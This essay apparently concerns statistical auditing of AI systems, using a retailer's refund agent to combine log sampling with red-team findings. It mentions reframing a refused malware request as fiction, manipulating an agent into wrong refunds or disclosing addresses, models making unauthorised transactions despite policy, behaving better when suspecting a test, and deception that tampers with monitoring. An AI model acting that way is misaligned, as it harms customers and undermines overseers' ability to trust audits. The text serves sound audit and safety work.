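Auditors usually don't know how likely a red teamer was to write a particular prompt or how often users will send it. Suppose a tester asks a model for help with malware and the model refuses. The tester rewrites the request as a scene in a novel, gets half an answer, and then asks the model to correct the code in the scene. The tester wrote the third prompt only because of the first two replies. Another tester might have given up or tried something else, so nobody can say how likely that prompt was.

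When a language model serves as an automated attacker, a program can calculate the probability that the model writes each attack, but not how often real users will send the same prompt. The attacker may also have almost no chance of writing many of the requests that users do send.

The success rate also depends on how many attempts count as one attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and another on 31%. The first method produced 392 responses to each request and used the most promising one, while the second produced a single response. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is 98%.

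Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model without disguising them. When they set the randomness high and tried each request 50 times, 83% of the requests got at least one response that counted as a success. The best attack in an earlier study of the same model had succeeded on 88%, though with a different grader. A reader who saw only the 88% could easily credit the attack with successes that repetition alone can produce.

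One suggestion is to define in advance which harmful requests are of interest, what counts as success and what the attacker may do. An auditor could then draw requests at random from that population, run a fixed attack on each, and use the results to estimate the attack's success rate on the rest. That rate would not show how often the model fails for ordinary users, who mostly make other requests and don't use the attack.

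Many red teams want an example showing that a failure is possible, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", rather than a measured rate. They can provide such an example without any selection probabilities.

### Turning a discovered failure into a stratum

An auditor can use a red team's discovery to decide where to sample, which can improve the estimate of prevalence. Suppose a red team discovers that a chatbot recommends unsafe doses of medicine to people who say they are nurses. The auditor writes a rule that software can apply to every logged conversation, such as "the user claims a medical job and asks about a dose". The rule matches 5,000 of the one million conversations in the log.

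The auditor draws 300 of the 5,000 at random and finds 24 failures, a rate of 8%. The auditor also draws 1,700 of the other 995,000 and finds one failure, a rate of 0.059%. The stratified estimator gives

0.005 × 8% + 0.995 × 0.059% ≈ 0.099%.

The red team's own attempts helped the auditor define the stratum but aren't counted in this calculation. In a simple random sample of 2,000 conversations, the auditor would have expected only about ten to match the rule, with a 45% chance that none of those ten contained a failure. Similarly, an accountant who traces a wrong invoice to one branch's old price list tests that branch separately.

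The auditor has to settle on the rule before drawing the 300 conversations. Otherwise, they could write a rule that matched only the failures already found, and the new stratum would appear to fail 100% of the time.

A poor rule makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the rule misses a nurse because she never mentions her job, her conversation stays among the other 995,000 and can still be sampled.

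A computer program can do both the search and the new sampling. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this with school mathematics problems. They varied the names and numbers in nine problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. On one problem, 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

Their program runs ten rounds of search. It draws versions evenly in the first round, then in each later round draws more versions containing the names and numbers that appeared in earlier failures. For the final estimate, it reserves a fixed share of the draws, such as 10%, for even sampling. This gives every version some chance of selection, and with a 10% share, no failure drawn at this stage can count more than ten times as much as it would under even sampling. The estimate can also use draws from the search because their selection probabilities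 are known, unlike those of a human red teamer's attempts.

In the best case, the program matched the precision of even sampling with 156 times fewer runs. This was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, where a failure meant that the model's most common answer in 16 tries was wrong. With four tries, the gain for the same model and problem was only 1.06 times. Taking the most common of many answers removes chance mistakes and leaves the ones the model makes consistently, which are easier to locate. Most users see a single answer, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be less effective in that case. On a problem where Gemini's failures were more common and more scattered, the gain was at most about 1.2 times.

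The same approach can work on a model's answers instead of its inputs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample more heavily from partly written answers that seem to be heading for a rare failure, and still estimate how often the model would produce that failure. A search can therefore adapt to its results and still yield a valid rate, provided that a program controls the selection and tracks the probabilities.

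Kim and colleagues could list every version of a problem and treat them all as equally common, but a conversation log contains only past requests. If none of those requests match the red team's rule, the new stratum is empty and adds nothing to the estimated rate, even though users may start making matching requests soon after someone publishes the attack.

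## Where the cases agree, where they differ, and how to write one audit conclusion

Attacks nobody has tried yet matter more in some of the six cases than in others, and the testers combine their results in different ways.

| Case | Can testers list the risky part? | Can they examine it in full? | Do they know the selection probabilities? | Can anyone steer inputs towards a weak spot? | How do the results combine? |
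|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receivables ledger | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they select at random | To a degree: staff can keep false invoices small | Addition |
| EU platform audits | Obligations yes, harmful content only in part | Seldom | Reports rarely give them | Yes: advertisers and people who post | One failure decides |
| OpenAI's simulated deployments | Only failures already seen | No | Yes for the simulation, no for the hard prompts | Yes: users | Judgement, from two separate results |
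| Two developers' release assessments | No | No | Only for a few random samples | Yes: users and outside attackers | Judgement |
| US tax audits | Yes, by risk score | Yes, for the highest scores | Yes in the 2022 design, often not in practice | To a degree: taxpayers choose what to claim | Weighted estimate |
| Risk-weighted tests of language models | Yes, in a fixed log or benchmark | Sometimes, though most designs sample it | Yes | Not in a fixed set of tests, but yes in later use | Weighted estimate |

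Testers can combine results arithmetically only where they have a list of items and know how likely each one was to be selected. The EU's auditors and the AI developers mostly lack one or both, so they rely on a fixed rule or on judgement. Addition and weighting are the same method, since a key item is one with a selection probability of 1.

The tax audits and OpenAI's hard prompts both showed that the raw failure rate among risky items is a poor estimate of the rate in the population.

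The cases differ most in how easily someone can search for a weak spot. A clerk who hides a false invoice or a taxpayer who tries a new deduction gets few chances, and may wait a year to learn whether it worked. Someone attacking a chatbot can try hundreds of wordings in an afternoon and see each result immediately.

### The ledger's premises applied to an AI system

The ledger calculation requires a complete list, items that stay fixed, an examination that gives the right answer, and a random draw with known selection probabilities. An AI audit can meet all four conditions if its conclusion is about past conversations, but not if it is about what the system will do next.

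A log may leave out deleted chats, crashed sessions or a second channel such as the telephone. An auditor can check the log against a record that someone else keeps. For example, every refund in the payment system that came from an AI agent should match a logged conversation. Auditors can't check future conversations this way because no list of them exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar check for the companies that build the most advanced models. Auditors would account for a company's use of computing power, which could reveal a large undisclosed training run.

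A transcript doesn't change after the conversation ends, but the system that produced it may. Brundage and colleagues use the term *configuration drift* for changes around a model that make an audit out of date. For example, a company might relax a filter, connect a new tool or send some users to a different model, which could make the risk much higher even if the original model is unchanged.

Reviewers can usually decide whether a refund followed a written policy, but they will disagree more about whether a reply to a distressed customer was harmful. A larger sample does not reduce the risk of misjudging such a reply, which is a non-sampling risk.

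The random draw is the easiest condition to meet if the auditor draws the sample from the full log. If the company supplies the sample, the auditor has to trust that nobody removed embarrassing conversations first.

### An audit of a customer-service agent

In this invented example, a retailer uses an AI agent that answers customers and can issue refunds. The agent's log for October 2026 contains 1,000,000 conversations. A conversation counts as a failure if the agent breaks the retailer's written policy, for example by paying a refund the customer isn't owed or revealing someone else's address. The retailer and the auditor agree on a tolerance of 1,500 failures, or 0.15% of conversations.

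The key items are the 2,000 conversations in which the agent paid a refund above $200. The auditor checks all of them and finds 12 failures. The auditor then draws 3,000 of the other 998,000 conversations at random and finds no failures.

By the zero-failure bound, the failure rate in the residual is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, at 95% confidence:

0.001 × 998,000 = 998 failures at most.

Adding the 12 known failures brings the upper limit for the month to about 1,010, which is within the tolerance, so the financial template works on a log.

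The upper limit is not the auditor's best estimate. The PCAOB's *AS 2810*, a standard on evaluating audit results, requires auditors to add up their best estimate of the total error in what they tested, including projections from samples. Here that estimate is 12, because a clean sample projects to zero. The result changes quickly if the sample contains failures:

| Failures in the sample of 3,000 | Best estimate for the month | Upper limit (95% confidence) | Result against a tolerance of 1,500 |
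|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | about 1,010 | Within tolerance |
| 1 | about 345 | about 1,590 | Not settled |
| 12 | about 4,000 | about 6,480 | Above tolerance |

One sampled failure represents about 333 conversations. With one failure, the best estimate would still be far below the tolerance, but the auditor could not rule out a rate above it. A sample of about 3,180 conversations would have let the auditor conclude that the rate was within the tolerance despite one failure. With 12 failures, even the lower limit is about 2,300 failed conversations, so the auditor can conclude that the agent exceeded the tolerance.

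If the reviewers recognise only four out of five failures, the upper limit after a clean sample rises from about 1,010 to roughly 1,260, which is still acceptable.

Choosing key items by the refund the agent paid also leaves a gap, because a conversation in which the customer was owed $900 and got nothing falls in the residual. The ledger has a similar problem with invoices recorded at far too low a value. The $200 threshold limits the total of wrongly paid refunds in the residual to just under $200,000, since there are 998 refunds of at most $200 each, but it doesn't limit the total of refunds the agent wrongly refused.

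### Keeping the red-team result out of the total

The auditor next hires a red team, which makes 5,000 attempts to manipulate the agent. Forty succeed, a rate of 0.8%.

Adding these 40 failures to the 12 in the log would make no sense, because the red team's conversations are not among the month's 1,000,000. Projecting the 0.8% rate to the residual would be worse, because it would imply about 7,980 failures there. A random sample of 3,000 would then contain about 24 failures on average, and the chance of finding none would be about three in 100 billion.

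The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence requires auditors to resolve conflicting evidence. These two results do not conflict, since they come from different kinds of requests. Customers mostly ask where their parcel is, while red teamers deliberately try to cheat.

The 0.8% also depends on how the agent was tested. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) points out that an attack success rate belongs to one test session and may not be reproducible. The rate also depends on the subject of the attacks. In the paper's example, testers should attack a banking chatbot with requests about banking. A red team that used a general list of harmful prompts on the retailer's agent might get a rate near zero and learn little about refunds.

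To turn 0.8% into a number of failures per month, the auditor would need to know how many customers attack the agent. Suppose 0.01% of conversations are hostile and the attackers are about as skilled as the red team:

1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.008 = 0.8 failures a month.

That is about one failure a month. It still should not go into the total, because the log already includes any hostile conversations from October, and the limit of 1,010 covers them.

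One failure a month sounds harmless, but a determined attacker does not stop after one try. If each try independently has a 0.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 500 tries is

1 − 0.992⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

The chance of at least one failure is about 8% in 10 tries and 55% in 100. One person making 500 tries would also send five times the 100 hostile conversations assumed for the whole month, so the estimate of one failure a month could be out of date within a day.

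The assumption that attempts are independent may be wrong. Suppose the red team used 100 methods 50 times each, and one method produced all 40 successes. That method works 80% of the time, so an attacker who knows it would probably succeed within a try or two. An attacker who knows only the other 99 might never succeed. The average success rate of 0.8% describes neither attacker, so the auditor should report the results for each method separately.

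A success rate averaged over scenarios also doesn't show how much the risk grows with more attempts. OpenAI reports that attackers who hid instructions in material read by GPT-6 Astra had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, averaged over the scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally hard and the attempts were independent, Astra's figure would mean about a 0.6% chance per attempt and a 95% chance of success within 500. But the same average could also arise if attacks always succeeded in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the others, in which case the chance would still be 8.5% after 500 attempts.

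### Four objections

The red team can't try every dangerous prompt, so it is often better to list the agent's actions and test each one, as an auditor examines every large invoice. The retailer's agent might have 25 actions, such as issuing a refund, changing an address or opening an order. The auditor can send each kind of request straight to the payment or customer database, without using the model, and check that the software refuses anything beyond the agent's permissions. If the software refuses every refund above $200 that lacks human approval, no prompt can make the agent issue one by itself.

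An instruction to the model is a much weaker limit than a software permission. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with and without a policy that told them when to ask for approval. Both models still made unauthorised transactions with the policy, though the rate fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra.

Permissions don't prevent harm that the agent causes through words alone, such as telling a customer that a recalled heater is safe. To test for this, the auditor can list the most dangerous questions and repeat each one. It takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate on one question is below 0.1%, so a list of 200 questions needs 600,000 runs. If every question passes, the auditor can be 95% confident that all 200 are below 0.1%, because any question at or above that rate had at most a 5% chance of passing. This is practical for short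 automated chats, but it doesn't cover other wordings of the same questions.

Attackers can also move into the residual. If people learn that the auditor checks every refund above $200, they can ask for five refunds of $190, as fraudsters do with invoices. The random sample gives some protection, since it has a 78% chance of including at least one of 500 such conversations. If there are only 100, the chance falls to 26%.

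Auditors can also make their choices harder to predict. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers audits of a company's financial controls, directs them to vary their tests from year to year for this reason. The retailer's auditor could change the $200 threshold without notice, or choose accounts by their total refunds instead of single conversations. Even with these changes, the limit of 1,010 applies only to October, and attackers could change their methods in November.

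Traffic and models change even when nobody is attacking. Williams and colleagues mention seasonal habits, world events, new outside tools and privacy rules that alter which conversations are available for testing. The retailer, for example, will get many more return requests after Christmas. Brundage and colleagues propose listing the conditions each audit finding depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and having the finding lapse automatically when one of them materially changes. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a material change in an AI system.

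Small random samples can catch a large deterioration between audits. If the agent's failure rate jumps to 1%, a sample of 300 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. Detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.1% would take many thousands of conversations, so the auditor still needs to know when the retailer changes something.

Finally, the agent may recognise the tests. This largely doesn't affect the log, because those conversations took place before the auditor chose which ones to read. But the red-team result of 0.8% is too low if the agent behaves better when it suspects a test, and may be too high if the agent thinks that a pretend refund harms nobody. To make the attempts more realistic, the auditor can use the ordinary customer channel and accounts with plausible purchase histories. Realistic context helped in OpenAI's measurements, where simulated deployments looked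 much less like tests than ordinary evaluations did. However, an obvious attempt at manipulation may still look like a test, even from a realistic account.

### When one finding should outweigh a good rate

The PCAOB's rules for auditing controls offer the best precedent. Under AS 2201, a control doesn't have to work every time to count as effective. The auditor judges the severity of a weakness by whether there is a reasonable possibility that an error will get past the company's controls and by how large that error could be, not by whether an error has already happened. The auditor doesn't have to express the possibility as a percentage.

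Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 5*, as the same standard was formerly numbered, a company's controls are not effective if they have one material weakness, even when its accounts contain no material misstatement. An auditor can therefore find that the accounts are right and still reach an adverse conclusion about the system that produced them.

The retailer's log is like the accounts, and the red team's finding is like the weakness. If the tries are independent, a patient attacker has a 98% chance of success, which is much more than a reasonable possibility. The conclusion depends on how much harm one success would do and whether anything else would stop it.

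AS 2201 lets the auditor take account of another control that makes up for the weakness, but only if that control is precise enough to catch a material error. A daily limit on refunds might contain losses from wrongful payments, but a manager's monthly review would not help a customer whose address the agent has already given to a stalker.

It also generally takes less evidence to show that a control isn't working than to show that it is, as the PCAOB notes. For example, one verified disclosure of an address establishes that the agent can be manipulated into revealing one, but five thousand failed attempts to manipulate it would not establish that it can't.

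### Draft conclusions for the retailer

The auditor has to write the criteria before testing, because no settled standard provides them. Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models* notes that ISO 42006, a 2025 standard for auditing how organisations manage AI, does not cover assurance of individual AI systems. The article argues that auditors should get involved anyway, using their professional judgement and techniques such as adversarial testing.

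Suppose the retailer and the auditor agree on two criteria. The agent may fail in no more than 0.15% of the month's conversations, and outsiders must not be able to manipulate it into causing serious harm. They define serious harm as losses above $10,000 a month or any disclosure of another customer's data.

Nobody can prove that manipulation is impossible, so the auditor reports on the second criterion only as far as the search supports. The following drafts use the same log and the same 40 successes but differ in what the red team obtained.

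A favourable conclusion might read:

> The agent met the failure-rate criterion in October 2026, and the auditor found no breach of the manipulation criterion. The auditor found 12 failures among all 2,000 conversations with large refunds and none in a random sample of 3,000 of the other 998,000. At 95% confidence, at most about 1,010 of the month's 1,000,000 conversations failed, which is below the tolerance of 1,500. In a separate search of the version in use on 31 October, 40 of 5,000 attempts to manipulate the agent succeeded. None obtained more than a $5 voucher, and the payment system limits vouchers to $2,000 a month in total. The search does not measure how often customers will encounter such failures, and it cannot rule out more serious ones.

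The draft reports the two results in separate sentences, and the 95% applies only to the log. The auditor has no equivalent percentage for the search, but could test the red team by planting known weaknesses in a test copy of the agent, as Kaur proposed for dangerous abilities. If the red team found 17 out of 20, adding that result to the draft would give readers some idea of how thorough the search was, though real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones.

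A qualified conclusion accepts the whole except for a named part. It suits a serious weakness that is confined to one function:

> Except for gift-card refunds, the agent met the failure-rate criterion in October 2026 and the auditor found no breach of the manipulation criterion. At 95% confidence, at most about 1,010 of the month's 1,000,000 conversations failed, and the criterion allows 1,500. In 40 of 5,000 attempts in a separate search, the tester persuaded the agent to refund a purchase to a gift card that the tester controlled. No other control limits these refunds, and losses could exceed $10,000 a month. The auditor found no similar weakness in the agent's other functions but cannot rule one out.

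Neither the PCAOB's rule on controls nor the EU's rule on platforms would allow this middle category for a failure of this kind, because under both, one serious failure decides the overall result. The retailer's auditor has a reason to be more flexible, since the weakness affects gift-card refunds, which the retailer could switch off without changing the rest of the agent.

An adverse conclusion puts the decisive finding first:

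> The agent did not meet the manipulation criterion in October 2026. In 40 of 5,000 attempts, testers obtained another customer's home address, and no other control would have prevented the disclosure. This finding determines the conclusion, whatever the failure rate in ordinary use. The agent met the separate failure-rate criterion. At 95% confidence, at most about 1,010 of the month's 1,000,000 conversations failed, and the tolerance was 1,500.

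The retailer might repair the weakness before the auditor reports. Under AS 2201, an auditor can rely on a new control only after it has operated long enough to be tested. For the agent, the auditor could repeat each of the 40 successful attacks 300 times, or 12,000 runs in total. If every run fails, the success rate of each attack is below about 1%. The red team would also need to try variations of the attacks, because a repair may block only the exact wording that testers reported.

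An auditor with no access to the log can describe what the red team found but can't state a failure rate. When a company restricts the scope of a controls audit, the PCAOB requires the auditor to decline to give an opinion or withdraw. Brundage and colleagues go further for AI companies, proposing that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and that disputes go to arbitration.

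### What the AI Assurance Levels add

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence readers can place in an audit. Audits at higher levels need more time and access, and rely less on the company's own statements.

| Level | Typical duration | Typical access | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the system and a little internal information | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and gaps between documents and practice |
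| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Internal documents, interviews, samples of logs and some access to the model's internals | Problems in systems or processes outside the sample, and hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, with authority to examine any area | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

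Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

At AAL-2, the auditors assume that the areas they sampled are representative. The retailer's auditor has a much stronger basis for conclusions about the log, because the random draw makes that assumption unnecessary. But the auditor needs a similar assumption for anything outside the log. If the retailer also runs a telephone agent, a good result for the chat agent is no evidence that the telephone agent is safe. Brundage and colleagues warn about this mistake, which they call portfolio blindness. A company may have one well-controlled product and a riskier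 system that the auditors never see.

The levels also leave out information that readers need. Two AAL-2 audits could have the same access and duration, but one could draw a random sample of 30 conversations and the other 3,000. If neither sample contained any failures, the upper limits on the failure rate would be about 9.5% and 0.1%. Readers could not learn about this difference from the level, or find out how hard the red team had tried.

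The paper gives an example of a conclusion for each level, and none contains a failure rate. In the AAL-1 example, a three-week search found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability. In the AAL-2 example, the auditor confirms that it reproduced the company's tests and that the company followed its release procedure. The examples for the two highest levels concern hidden training runs and compliance with agreed restrictions. These conclusions are important for a company that develops frontier models, but a customer can't learn from them how often the product fails.

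An assurance level would therefore work best as an addition to the draft conclusions. The framework is for frontier developers, so it applies to a retailer only by analogy. An auditor who spent three weeks on the chat agent and accepted the retailer's word that the log was complete would be near AAL-1. One who spent months on the audit, extracted the log independently, interviewed staff and confirmed which version customers were using would be closer to AAL-2. Both auditors would calculate 1,010, but readers should trust the second auditor's figure more.

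### Reasons to refuse a single conclusion

An auditor could reasonably report the failure rate and the red team's findings without combining them into one conclusion. The two results have no common unit, so any rule for combining them requires a judgement about how many small failures equal one serious one. Different readers also need different results. A shopper may care most about the failure rate, while the retailer's security staff need the details of the 40 attacks.

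A single verdict can also mislead. Most platforms in the EU's audits received a negative overall opinion, although few of the individual conclusions were negative. A favourable verdict could make a system look better than the audit showed, because the retailer could advertise that its agent had passed an independent audit and leave out the sentence about what the search could not rule out.

When the PCAOB wrote *Auditing Standard No. 4*, on whether a weakness that a company has already reported still exists, it considered changing the form of the opinion. It kept a single opinion, which it called "the simplest and clearest form of communication" for that work. A single conclusion also makes practical sense for the retailer, which has to decide whether to keep the agent running. If the auditor won't combine the evidence, a manager who knows less about it will have to do so.

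The argument for a single conclusion is stronger for the retailer, because the auditor can list the agent's actions, software can limit most of the possible losses, and the criteria specify in advance which findings override a low failure rate. A general-purpose model that might help someone build a weapon has none of these advantages. No list covers everything people could ask it to do, and one success could be catastrophic. The auditor can still publish the model's failure rate in ordinary use and describe the search for dangerous abilities. If neither supports reasonable assurance about the worst outcomes, the auditor should decline to give a conclusion on them and explain why, as the European Commission already requires of platform auditors.
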